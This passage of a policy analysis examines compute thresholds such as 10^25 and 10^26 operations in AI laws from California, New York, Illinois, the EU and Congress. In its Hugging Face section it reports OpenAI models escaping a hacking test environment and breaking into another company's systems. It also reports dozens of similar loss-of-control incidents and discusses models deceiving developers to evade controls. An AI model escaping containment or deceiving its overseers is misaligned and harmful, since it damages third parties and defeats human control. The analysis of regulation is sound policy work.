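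The duties were much heavier than those in the executive order. Before training began, a developer would have needed protection against theft, a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down completely. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026.

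The $100 million cost condition would have excluded some models that passed the compute condition. At the rental price Heim and Koessler assumed, training with 10^26 operations costs about $70 million, so a model would have needed about 1.4 × 10^26 operations to meet both conditions. As chips got cheaper, $100 million would have bought more operations, and the effective compute threshold would have risen.

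From 2027 a state agency could have changed the compute threshold, but the bill gave it no power to lower the $100 million cost threshold. Reducing the compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations to cover smaller models would have achieved very little, because training a model with 10^25 operations costs far less than $100 million.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued in his veto message that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied regardless of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting or to make critical decisions.

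Newsom was right that a size threshold misses some dangerous models, as specialised biology models and distilled models show. But that is a better reason to add a second trigger for small models than to leave large ones unregulated. The second trigger would be hard to write, because legislators would have to describe a dangerous small model precisely enough for its developer to recognise it.

### SB 53 and the revenue test

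After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, which they published in June 2025 as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. The report sorts possible thresholds into four kinds, based on the developer, the cost of development, the model's abilities or its impact. It warns against general measures of company size, because small companies such as China's DeepSeek can build very influential models. It also advises against using training compute alone.

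Senate Bill 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, sets thresholds for both training compute and company size. *California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer. Every developer of such a model must publish basic facts about it and report critical safety incidents. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including their affiliates' revenue, must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their risk assessments.

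A start-up with plenty of investors' money but only $50 million in revenue could therefore train one of the world's most capable models without publishing a safety plan. Revenue is a poor guide to how much harm a company's model could do, though it is a reasonable test of whether the company can afford the paperwork. The expert report accepts exempting small businesses when the aim is to encourage them.

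SB 53 also covers fewer companies that adapt other people's models. SB 1047 had a separate threshold for fine-tuning, whereas SB 53 applies to a developer that has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations. A company that downloads a frontier model and retrains it with little compute appears not to be covered.

Legislators narrowed SB 53 several times before passing it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the changes made to satisfy opponents. Legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, removed models below the compute threshold, dropped a requirement for independent audits, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. They also took away the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers the law covers. Instead, the state's Department of Technology will recommend changes every year,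 starting by January 1, 2027, and the legislature will decide whether to make them.

Newsom's objection to SB 1047 applies equally to the compute threshold in SB 53. The legislature acknowledged in the law's opening findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future and that this may require another law. The bills differ mainly in the burden they place on developers. SB 53 requires companies to explain what they do about catastrophic risk, which makes an imperfect threshold easier to accept.

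### New York, Illinois and Congress

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, began with a similar compute threshold but applied only to models whose training compute cost more than $100 million. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model. According to the Center for Data Innovation, amendments in March 2026 removed the cost minimum and the distillation provision and adopted California's language.

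These amendments widen the act's coverage in one way and narrow it in another. With the cost floor gone, the act can cover a model that took slightly more than 10^26 operations and cost $70 million to train. But it no longer covers a small model that learned from a large one, unless the small model's own training passes 10^26 operations. The distillation clause had addressed one of the best-known weaknesses of compute thresholds, and New York dropped it to match California.

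Illinois used the same figure in Senate Bill 315. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists the bill, along with the California and New York laws, as one of three frontier AI laws that states have enacted. In Congress, a bipartisan discussion draft called the Great American AI Act copies the figure.

| Rule | Metric | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | Training compute | 10^26, or 10^23 for mainly biological data | Revoked January 2025 |
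| US Executive Order 14110 | Parameters, as part of a definition | At least "tens of billions" | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | Training compute | 10^25, which developers can contest | In force; fines possible since August 2, 2026 |
| EU guidelines | Training compute | 10^23 for a general-purpose model; a third of the original's compute for a modifier | Published July 2025; not binding |
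| California SB 1047 | Training compute and cost | 10^26 and $100 million | Vetoed September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Training compute, plus revenue for the strictest duties | 10^26, plus $500 million | Enacted September 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act | Training compute | 10^26; cost floor and distilled models removed | Signed December 2025, amended March 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Training compute | 10^26 | Enacted 2026 |
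| Great American AI Act | Training compute | 10^26 | Discussion draft |

The duties attached to these numbers vary much more than the numbers do. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares nine frameworks and finds that Illinois requires outside evaluation of models, while California and New York only ask developers to disclose whether they used it. New York requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) explains that the European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million.

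### Why the trigger was not a test

Developers know their compute early, and outsiders can sometimes check it. To use a test score instead, legislators would have had to choose a test, and the obvious choices have become less useful over time.

If a 2023 law had covered every model scoring at least 90% on MMLU, it would have excluded GPT-4o, which scored 88.7% in 2024, but covered GPT-4.1, which scored 90.2% in 2025. A different choice of prompts could close that 1.5-point gap. Once companies stopped reporting MMLU scores, the state would have had to run the test itself or write a new one into law.

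Time horizons came too late for the first laws, since METR, a non-profit, published its method in March 2025. They would also have been awkward to use as a legal threshold. METR's estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214 when it changed its set of tasks. If the threshold had been three hours, that change would have given OpenAI new legal duties. OpenAI could not have checked the result either, because METR keeps most of the tasks secret.

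A legal trigger also changes what companies want from a test. They normally work hard to get high scores, which attract customers. If a high score brought audits and possible fines, a company would have a reason to test its model with poor prompts and few attempts, and the resulting low score might be hard to disprove. Compute is harder to game this way, as Heim and Koessler argued.

The EU does use test results alongside its compute threshold. Developers can submit benchmark scores when they contest the presumption, and the European Commission can consider them when it designates a model below the threshold. The Commission may also use benchmarks in future to decide which models are general-purpose, but it considers a compute threshold the most suitable approach for now.

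### How 10^26 spread

The American figure spread by copying, as the wording of the laws shows. Biden's order counted "integer or floating-point operations", and both California bills repeat the phrase. SB 1047 also used the order's criteria for a computing cluster, a peak of 10^20 operations per second and a minimum network speed of 100 gigabits per second. CSIS traces the high compute thresholds in American state bills to the order.

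Each legislature had good reasons to copy an existing threshold. A developer that sells the same model across the country would rather work out only once whether the rules apply. A state that chose 3 × 10^25 would have had to defend that number against lobbyists who could point to another state's 10^26. New York had already passed its own definition when it adopted California's wording instead, which shows how strong the pressure for a common definition can be.

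The use of the same number in several laws doesn't mean that legislators independently judged it to be right. It began as a temporary threshold for a reporting requirement in an order, and officials were expected to replace it. State legislators put it into permanent statutes after the order was no longer in force, mostly without the order's separate threshold for biology.

California's review process may reinforce the reliance on compute. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the Department of Technology, in its yearly recommendations, to prefer definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify and that tell developers early whether the law applies to them. These criteria all favour compute. The department must also follow any definition in federal law, as far as that suits the purposes of SB 53. If Congress passes the current draft, the federal definition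 will contain the number that California already uses.

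## What the legal thresholds have caught and missed

Compute thresholds can cover too many harmless models or miss dangerous ones. Forecasts and counts of covered models give some idea of the first problem. Missed models are harder to see, because nobody has to report a model that the law does not cover. Two events in 2026 drew attention to missed models. In July, OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems, and in December, Anthropic said how little compute most of its new models had needed.

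### How many models pass the thresholds

Kumar and Manning forecast how many models would exceed each threshold by the end of each year through 2028. Past data on training suggested that the compute used for AI would grow 6.3-fold a year, while a forecast based on chip production and data centre construction suggested 3.4-fold. They gave the second figure three times the weight of the first, for an estimate of about 4.1-fold. They then assumed that 40% of this compute would go to training models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

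Kumar and Manning next divided the training compute among models of different sizes. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest accounted for about 90% of that compute, and models in the next tenfold range for about 9%. Each model in the lower range uses about a tenth as much compute, so the two ranges contain roughly equal numbers of models. They assumed that this pattern would continue and ran the calculation 1,000 times, varying the growth rate, the pattern and the share of compute that goes to the single largest model.

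| By the end of | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Models above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

The ranges in brackets are 90% intervals. Epoch AI counted 24 models above 10^25 at the end of 2024, almost exactly the forecast. By mid-April 2025 the count had reached about 30, including six from the previous two months, and two models had passed 10^26. If developers had kept releasing three a month above the lower threshold, the total would now be about 90, within the forecast range for the end of 2026.

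This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. For 2024, Kumar and Manning set the size of the largest model to its known value. They also checked their method against the counts for 2020 to 2023, and every count fell within the predicted range, but they had built the method using data from those years.

The forecast for 10^26 is the less reliable of the two. It assumes that companies will keep putting a steady share of their compute into training bigger models for release. Since 2024 they have moved much of that compute into experiments and reinforcement learning, and several of the best models have been smaller than the trend predicted. The number of models above 10^26 may therefore be near the bottom of the forecast range.

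The totals also don't show how many models a regulator has to supervise, because they are cumulative and include models that developers have since retired. The central forecasts imply about 32 new models above 10^25 in 2026 and 48 in 2028. Some of these will be outside any given law, since neither European nor American rules would normally apply to a model available only in China. One company may also release several of them under a single safety plan, which reduces the work of supervising them.

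Catching these extra models isn't always a mistake, because better methods may make a 2026 model far more capable than a 2023 model with the same training compute. Kumar and Manning's concern is that a regulator may not have enough staff to oversee so many models. They suggest adding staff and setting lighter duties for the less risky models, or excluding some models altogether. The EU already allows some exclusions through its procedure for contesting the presumption of systemic risk.

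### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of some of its models when they escaped the test environment, reached the internet and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI announced this publicly and informed the EU's AI Office, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026).

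OpenAI is based in San Francisco, and California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents. But the state said the break-in did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). There are two explanations for this, and they call for different amendments.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says the incident fell outside the rules because they rely on a compute threshold of 10^26 operations, according to IT之家. If he is right, California may have lost a report of the incident when legislators dropped models below the threshold from SB 53, a change the California Assembly analysis lists. But McCandlish acknowledges that Anthropic can't see other developers' training data, so he may not know how much compute OpenAI's models used.

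The other explanation is the law's definition of harm. Under SB 53, losing control of a frontier model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, which means a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A separate clause covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A break-in that hurt nobody and did far less than $1 billion in damage would probably not meet any of these criteria, however large the model was.

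The definition of harm seems the more likely obstacle, because the state's answer was about whether the incident was serious enough to report, not whether the model was big enough. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Pho that Governor Newsom should have accepted the earlier bill. SB 1047 had the same compute threshold, so it would have been no better at covering a smaller model. But it would have required developers to report a model that acted on its own in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been injured yet.

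If so, lowering the compute threshold alone would not have made the incident reportable. California would also have had to require reports of near misses.

Herbosch concludes that the incident was reportable under the EU's AI Act. The Act's reporting duty applies at a tenth of California's compute threshold, and its definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to property, even if nobody is hurt. Herbosch warns that future incidents may not be reportable. For example, an experimental model that a company never puts on the European market would be a difficult case, because the Act mainly regulates models offered there.

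The following month, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In November the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company, alleging that it had failed to secure and monitor its tests adequately. *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (Focal News, 2026) reports that OpenAI has acknowledged 79 other incidents in which it lost control of models or they gained access to outside networks. A lawsuit can punish a company after a serious breach, but it is less useful for learning about dozens of smaller ones in time to fix the cause.

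*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement SB 53, describes the law as a way to gather evidence about AI risks for later policy. That purpose makes the gap in incident reporting more serious than it would be in a law meant only to prevent disasters. The study lists better reporting of serious incidents among the things California still needs.

### What Anthropic disclosed

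McCandlish wrote on X on December 4 that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used less than 10^26 FLOP, and many had used considerably less. He gave no totals for individual models, but he later clarified that the figure includes post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). This matters because SB 53 counts post-training too.

"Most" leaves open whether Anthropic's very largest models exceed 10^26 operations. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guesses that the Mythos and Fable models do, and probably Opus 5.5, but that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 do not. He had previously estimated that the Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26. If his new guess is right, the old estimate was more than three times too high and put those models on the wrong side of the legal threshold. He now thinks several of his assumptions may have been wrong, including the number format and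 how efficiently the chips ran.

Most of the Claude models were probably trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. McCandlish expects a threshold of 10^25 to bring more of them under regulation, which implies that those models exceed it. The EU presumes that models in this range pose systemic risk, but California's model-specific duties don't apply to them. If Anthropic has trained at least one model above 10^26, California still requires it to publish a safety plan as a large developer. But the company would not have to publish basic facts about its smaller models or report incidents involving them.

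McCandlish said that outsiders had overestimated the compute Anthropic needs, and that much of the recent progress had come from better algorithms. He expects AI to do more of the research on algorithms, so capabilities could improve faster even if training runs hardly grow. He still regards compute as essential to AI development, but wants regulators to also consider what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research.

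backslashN calls the disclosure bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on verifying compute. Some of these plans would let researchers publish better training methods because they assume governments would be monitoring every cluster big enough to exploit them. If a frontier model needs less compute than the planners thought, a smaller, unmonitored cluster might be enough to train one.

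Nesov replies that this depends on where the dangerous abilities begin. Suppose Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and methods have since become three times as efficient. A developer would still need 10^26 operations to match it, and more to match a stronger model. If those guesses are right, monitoring large clusters would still cover the most capable models for now, but with a much smaller safety margin.

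Anthropic has published no records that would let outsiders check the claim. The company had some reason to make the claim, which supports a policy it was already promoting and makes its researchers look efficient. But laboratories usually keep these figures secret, and McCandlish acknowledged that revealing them would help competitors. He also expects the policy to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because he believes its training is unusually efficient.

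### The dispute over 10^25

Anthropic described 10^26 as a starting point when it supported SB 53. In June 2026 it began recommending 10^25 for models from large developers. That month it also published a policy framework under which governments could block risky models (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*).

By October Anthropic was showing members of Congress a confidential draft bill. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) quotes a company spokesperson as saying that the bill represents the June proposals. The bill would override some state AI laws, so its definitions could replace California's.

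David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to the draft's threshold on October 17. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he thought some of the ideas could be reasonable if applied only to "true frontier companies", but expected the bill as written to eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. On November 30 he added that big laboratories could afford compliance more easily than small ones, giving them a competitive advantage. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) puts leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

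Sacks is right that fixed costs take up a larger share of a small project's budget. If testing and paperwork cost $1 million for each model, they would add about 14% to the cost of a run of 10^25 operations and 1.4% to the cost of a run of 10^26, at the chip price Heim and Koessler assumed. He is also right that smaller companies will come to reach a fixed threshold over time. If chips keep getting cheaper at the rate Epoch AI reports, a run of 10^25 that costs $7 million now would cost less than $1 million in about five years, which many start-ups could afford.

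The argument that 10^25 operations is far below the frontier has been much weaker since McCandlish's disclosure, which came four days after Sacks's second set of remarks. Some models that advanced the frontier in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations. A threshold of 10^27 would exclude all of them, and even Grok 4.

A company-size test would answer most of the objection about small firms. McCandlish describes Anthropic's proposal as one for large developers, and SB 53 already has a revenue condition for its heaviest duties. If Congress combined a threshold of 10^25 with a similar condition, a start-up that spent $7 million on a model would have few duties. The condition would also exempt a small company with a dangerous model. Congress could reduce that risk by requiring small developers to report incidents, which would take little work unless an incident occurred.

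California had meanwhile begun revising its own law. On November 18 Newsom's administration published a review, with advice from four outside experts, after what it called dozens of incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited flaws on outside platforms. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists the review's main recommendations. The state would set baseline safety standards, and independent testers would check models during training, development and use. Companies would report more kinds of incident and prepare ways to shut their models down. In an emergency the state could order a shutdown, and it could also limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors.

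Assembly Bill 1, which Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced on December 7, would add many of these ideas to SB 53. As introduced, it uses the lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *RTFB*. It would also place independent evaluators inside companies, strengthen enforcement and treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, strongly supports the bill but expects legislators to fix technical problems in it. The speaker of the Assembly is a co-author, which improves the bill's chances, but neither chamber has passed it.

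The new threshold would bring more Claude models under California's rules. For an incident like the one in July, the bill's revised provisions on critical safety incidents may matter more than the threshold.

### Other ways to draw the line

Lowering the threshold tenfold would cover the models it is known to miss today, but would offset only about a year of algorithmic progress, by Anson Ho's best guess of the rate. Legislators and companies have therefore proposed several other rules. These differ in how early a developer knows that a rule applies, whether outsiders can check it, and how closely it matches the risk.

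| Basis for the rule | When a developer knows | Can outsiders check? | Match with risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or spending of the company | Before any training | Mostly, from accounts | Covers all of a large company's models, but misses small companies |
| Compute relative to the largest model | Before training, if the regulator publishes the figure | Only if developers disclose totals | Follows the leaders, but releases older models that are still dangerous |
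| Pre-training loss | By forecast before training, by measurement during it | With access to the model and a shared test text | Reflects better methods, but ignores reinforcement learning |
| Share of compute spent on AI research | When the company sets its budget | Chip use is easier to check than its purpose | Concerns self-improvement only |
| Dangerous capability | After at least some training | With access to the model | Closest match, for dangers that have a test |
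| Federal review of each model | Unclear | No, because the rules are secret | Unknown |

Rules that apply to companies rather than individual models would have avoided any argument about the size of the models that attacked Hugging Face. A law that covers OpenAI as a company can cover its experimental, unreleased and small models. An auditor can also confirm revenue or research spending more easily than the total compute used in one training run, and a company can't escape the rule by training more efficiently. Such rules would still miss small developers with distilled models.

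Someone also has to decide which companies a law covers. Josh Becker, who introduced Senate Bill 27 in California on the same day as AB 1, said the bill would apply to the five laboratories moving fastest, according to Focal News, but he did not name them. Identifying the fastest laboratories requires a measure, and the obvious candidates are the benchmark scores, time horizons and research speeds that legislators have so far avoided using as triggers.

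A relative threshold would keep the number of covered models steady. Kumar and Manning suggest that a regulator could record the largest training run to date and, for the next three months, apply the rules to any new model trained with at least a tenth as much compute. They forecast a median of 14 to 16 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest, with no upward trend through 2028, although the 90% range for a single year is about 6 to 35. If Grok 4 is still the largest, the threshold today would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

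That stability is convenient for the regulator, but the excluded models may still be dangerous. Suppose a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations can help an amateur make a biological weapon. A year later, after a tenfold gain in efficiency, a developer could build an equally dangerous model with 5 × 10^24. If the largest training run had grown fivefold in the meantime, the threshold would have risen to 2.5 × 10^26, fifty times what the newer model needs. A relative threshold therefore suits rules about unfamiliar abilities better than rules about a specific known danger. It also requires companies to disclose how many operations their largest training runs used, which most keep secret.

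*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a proposal that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made in November. Laboratories would adopt common limits based on pre-training loss and other measurements, and each would promise not to cross a limit until it had reached a given milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. Companies often express loss as perplexity. A perplexity of eight means that the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones, so lower is better.

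A limit based on loss would deal with the problem McCandlish described, because it would not drift as pre-training methods improve. If a company found a way to reach the same loss with a third of the compute, it would hit the limit at that lower amount. Developers can forecast loss from smaller runs, which would give them early warning. But laboratories would have to measure it on the same text and in comparable units, because some text is much easier to predict. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the lead author of the 2020 scaling laws, published his company's own loss curve in reply to OpenAI's. He considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it to set a limit. Loss is measured before reinforcement learning, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in how well they write code or break into a network.

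SB 27 would cap the share of computing power that the leading companies devote to recursive self-improvement. Companies would also have to wait before using a new model internally to train others. They would report each month how much compute went to safety and how much to improving capabilities, and independent evaluators would check the reports. California's emergency services office would review the cap and the waiting period every quarter. Mowshowitz adds that the bill would set minimum spending on safety and could lead to limits on how fast capabilities advance.

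A 20% cap on the share of a company's chips used for this research would not limit the number used. A company with one million chips could use 200,000 of them, and if it bought another million, it could use 400,000 and still comply. Nor would the cap stop the research from producing more per chip. The bill's other provisions might, since a waiting period slows each round of improvement no matter how many chips a company has.

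Evaluators would also have to decide what counts. A cloud provider can see that a customer used 10,000 chips for a week, but the work may be hard to classify, because an experiment that makes a chatbot cheaper to run may also make the next model easier to train. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon supports AB 1 but, according to Mowshowitz, worries about SB 27's caps on fractions of compute. Mowshowitz endorses the bill despite the risk of poor implementation, because he thinks full recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away. That trade is reasonable if he is right about the timing, but if he is wrong by several years, legislators would have had time to test the definitions first.

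Anthropic's draft federal bill would use compute to decide which models get attention, but the government could block a model only on the basis of danger. According to Politico's account, as relayed by Bot Mutiny, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine laboratories and their frontier models. If they found an imminent risk of a kind named in the bill, they would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. The laboratories could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results, though an evaluator who hopes for repeat business may still hesitate to find fault.

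The government could then block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. This test matches the restriction to the danger much better than a ban based on compute would, but it would be very hard to meet. Officials would have to show that a disaster was imminent, and evaluators can rarely show that about an unreleased model.

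The federal government already reviews some models case by case. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary arrangement under which companies would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. Conner (2026) argues in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that the result works like a licensing system. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI later limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

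Reviewers who assess each model separately can consider test results, safeguards and who will have access, which a compute count leaves out, so they could stop a dangerous small model or approve a harmless large one. But the government has not published its framework. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that many details were confidential, and in October Conner still could not determine which models the framework covered. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether officials treat similar models alike, and a developer without contacts in the administration has no published rule to consult before it pays for training.
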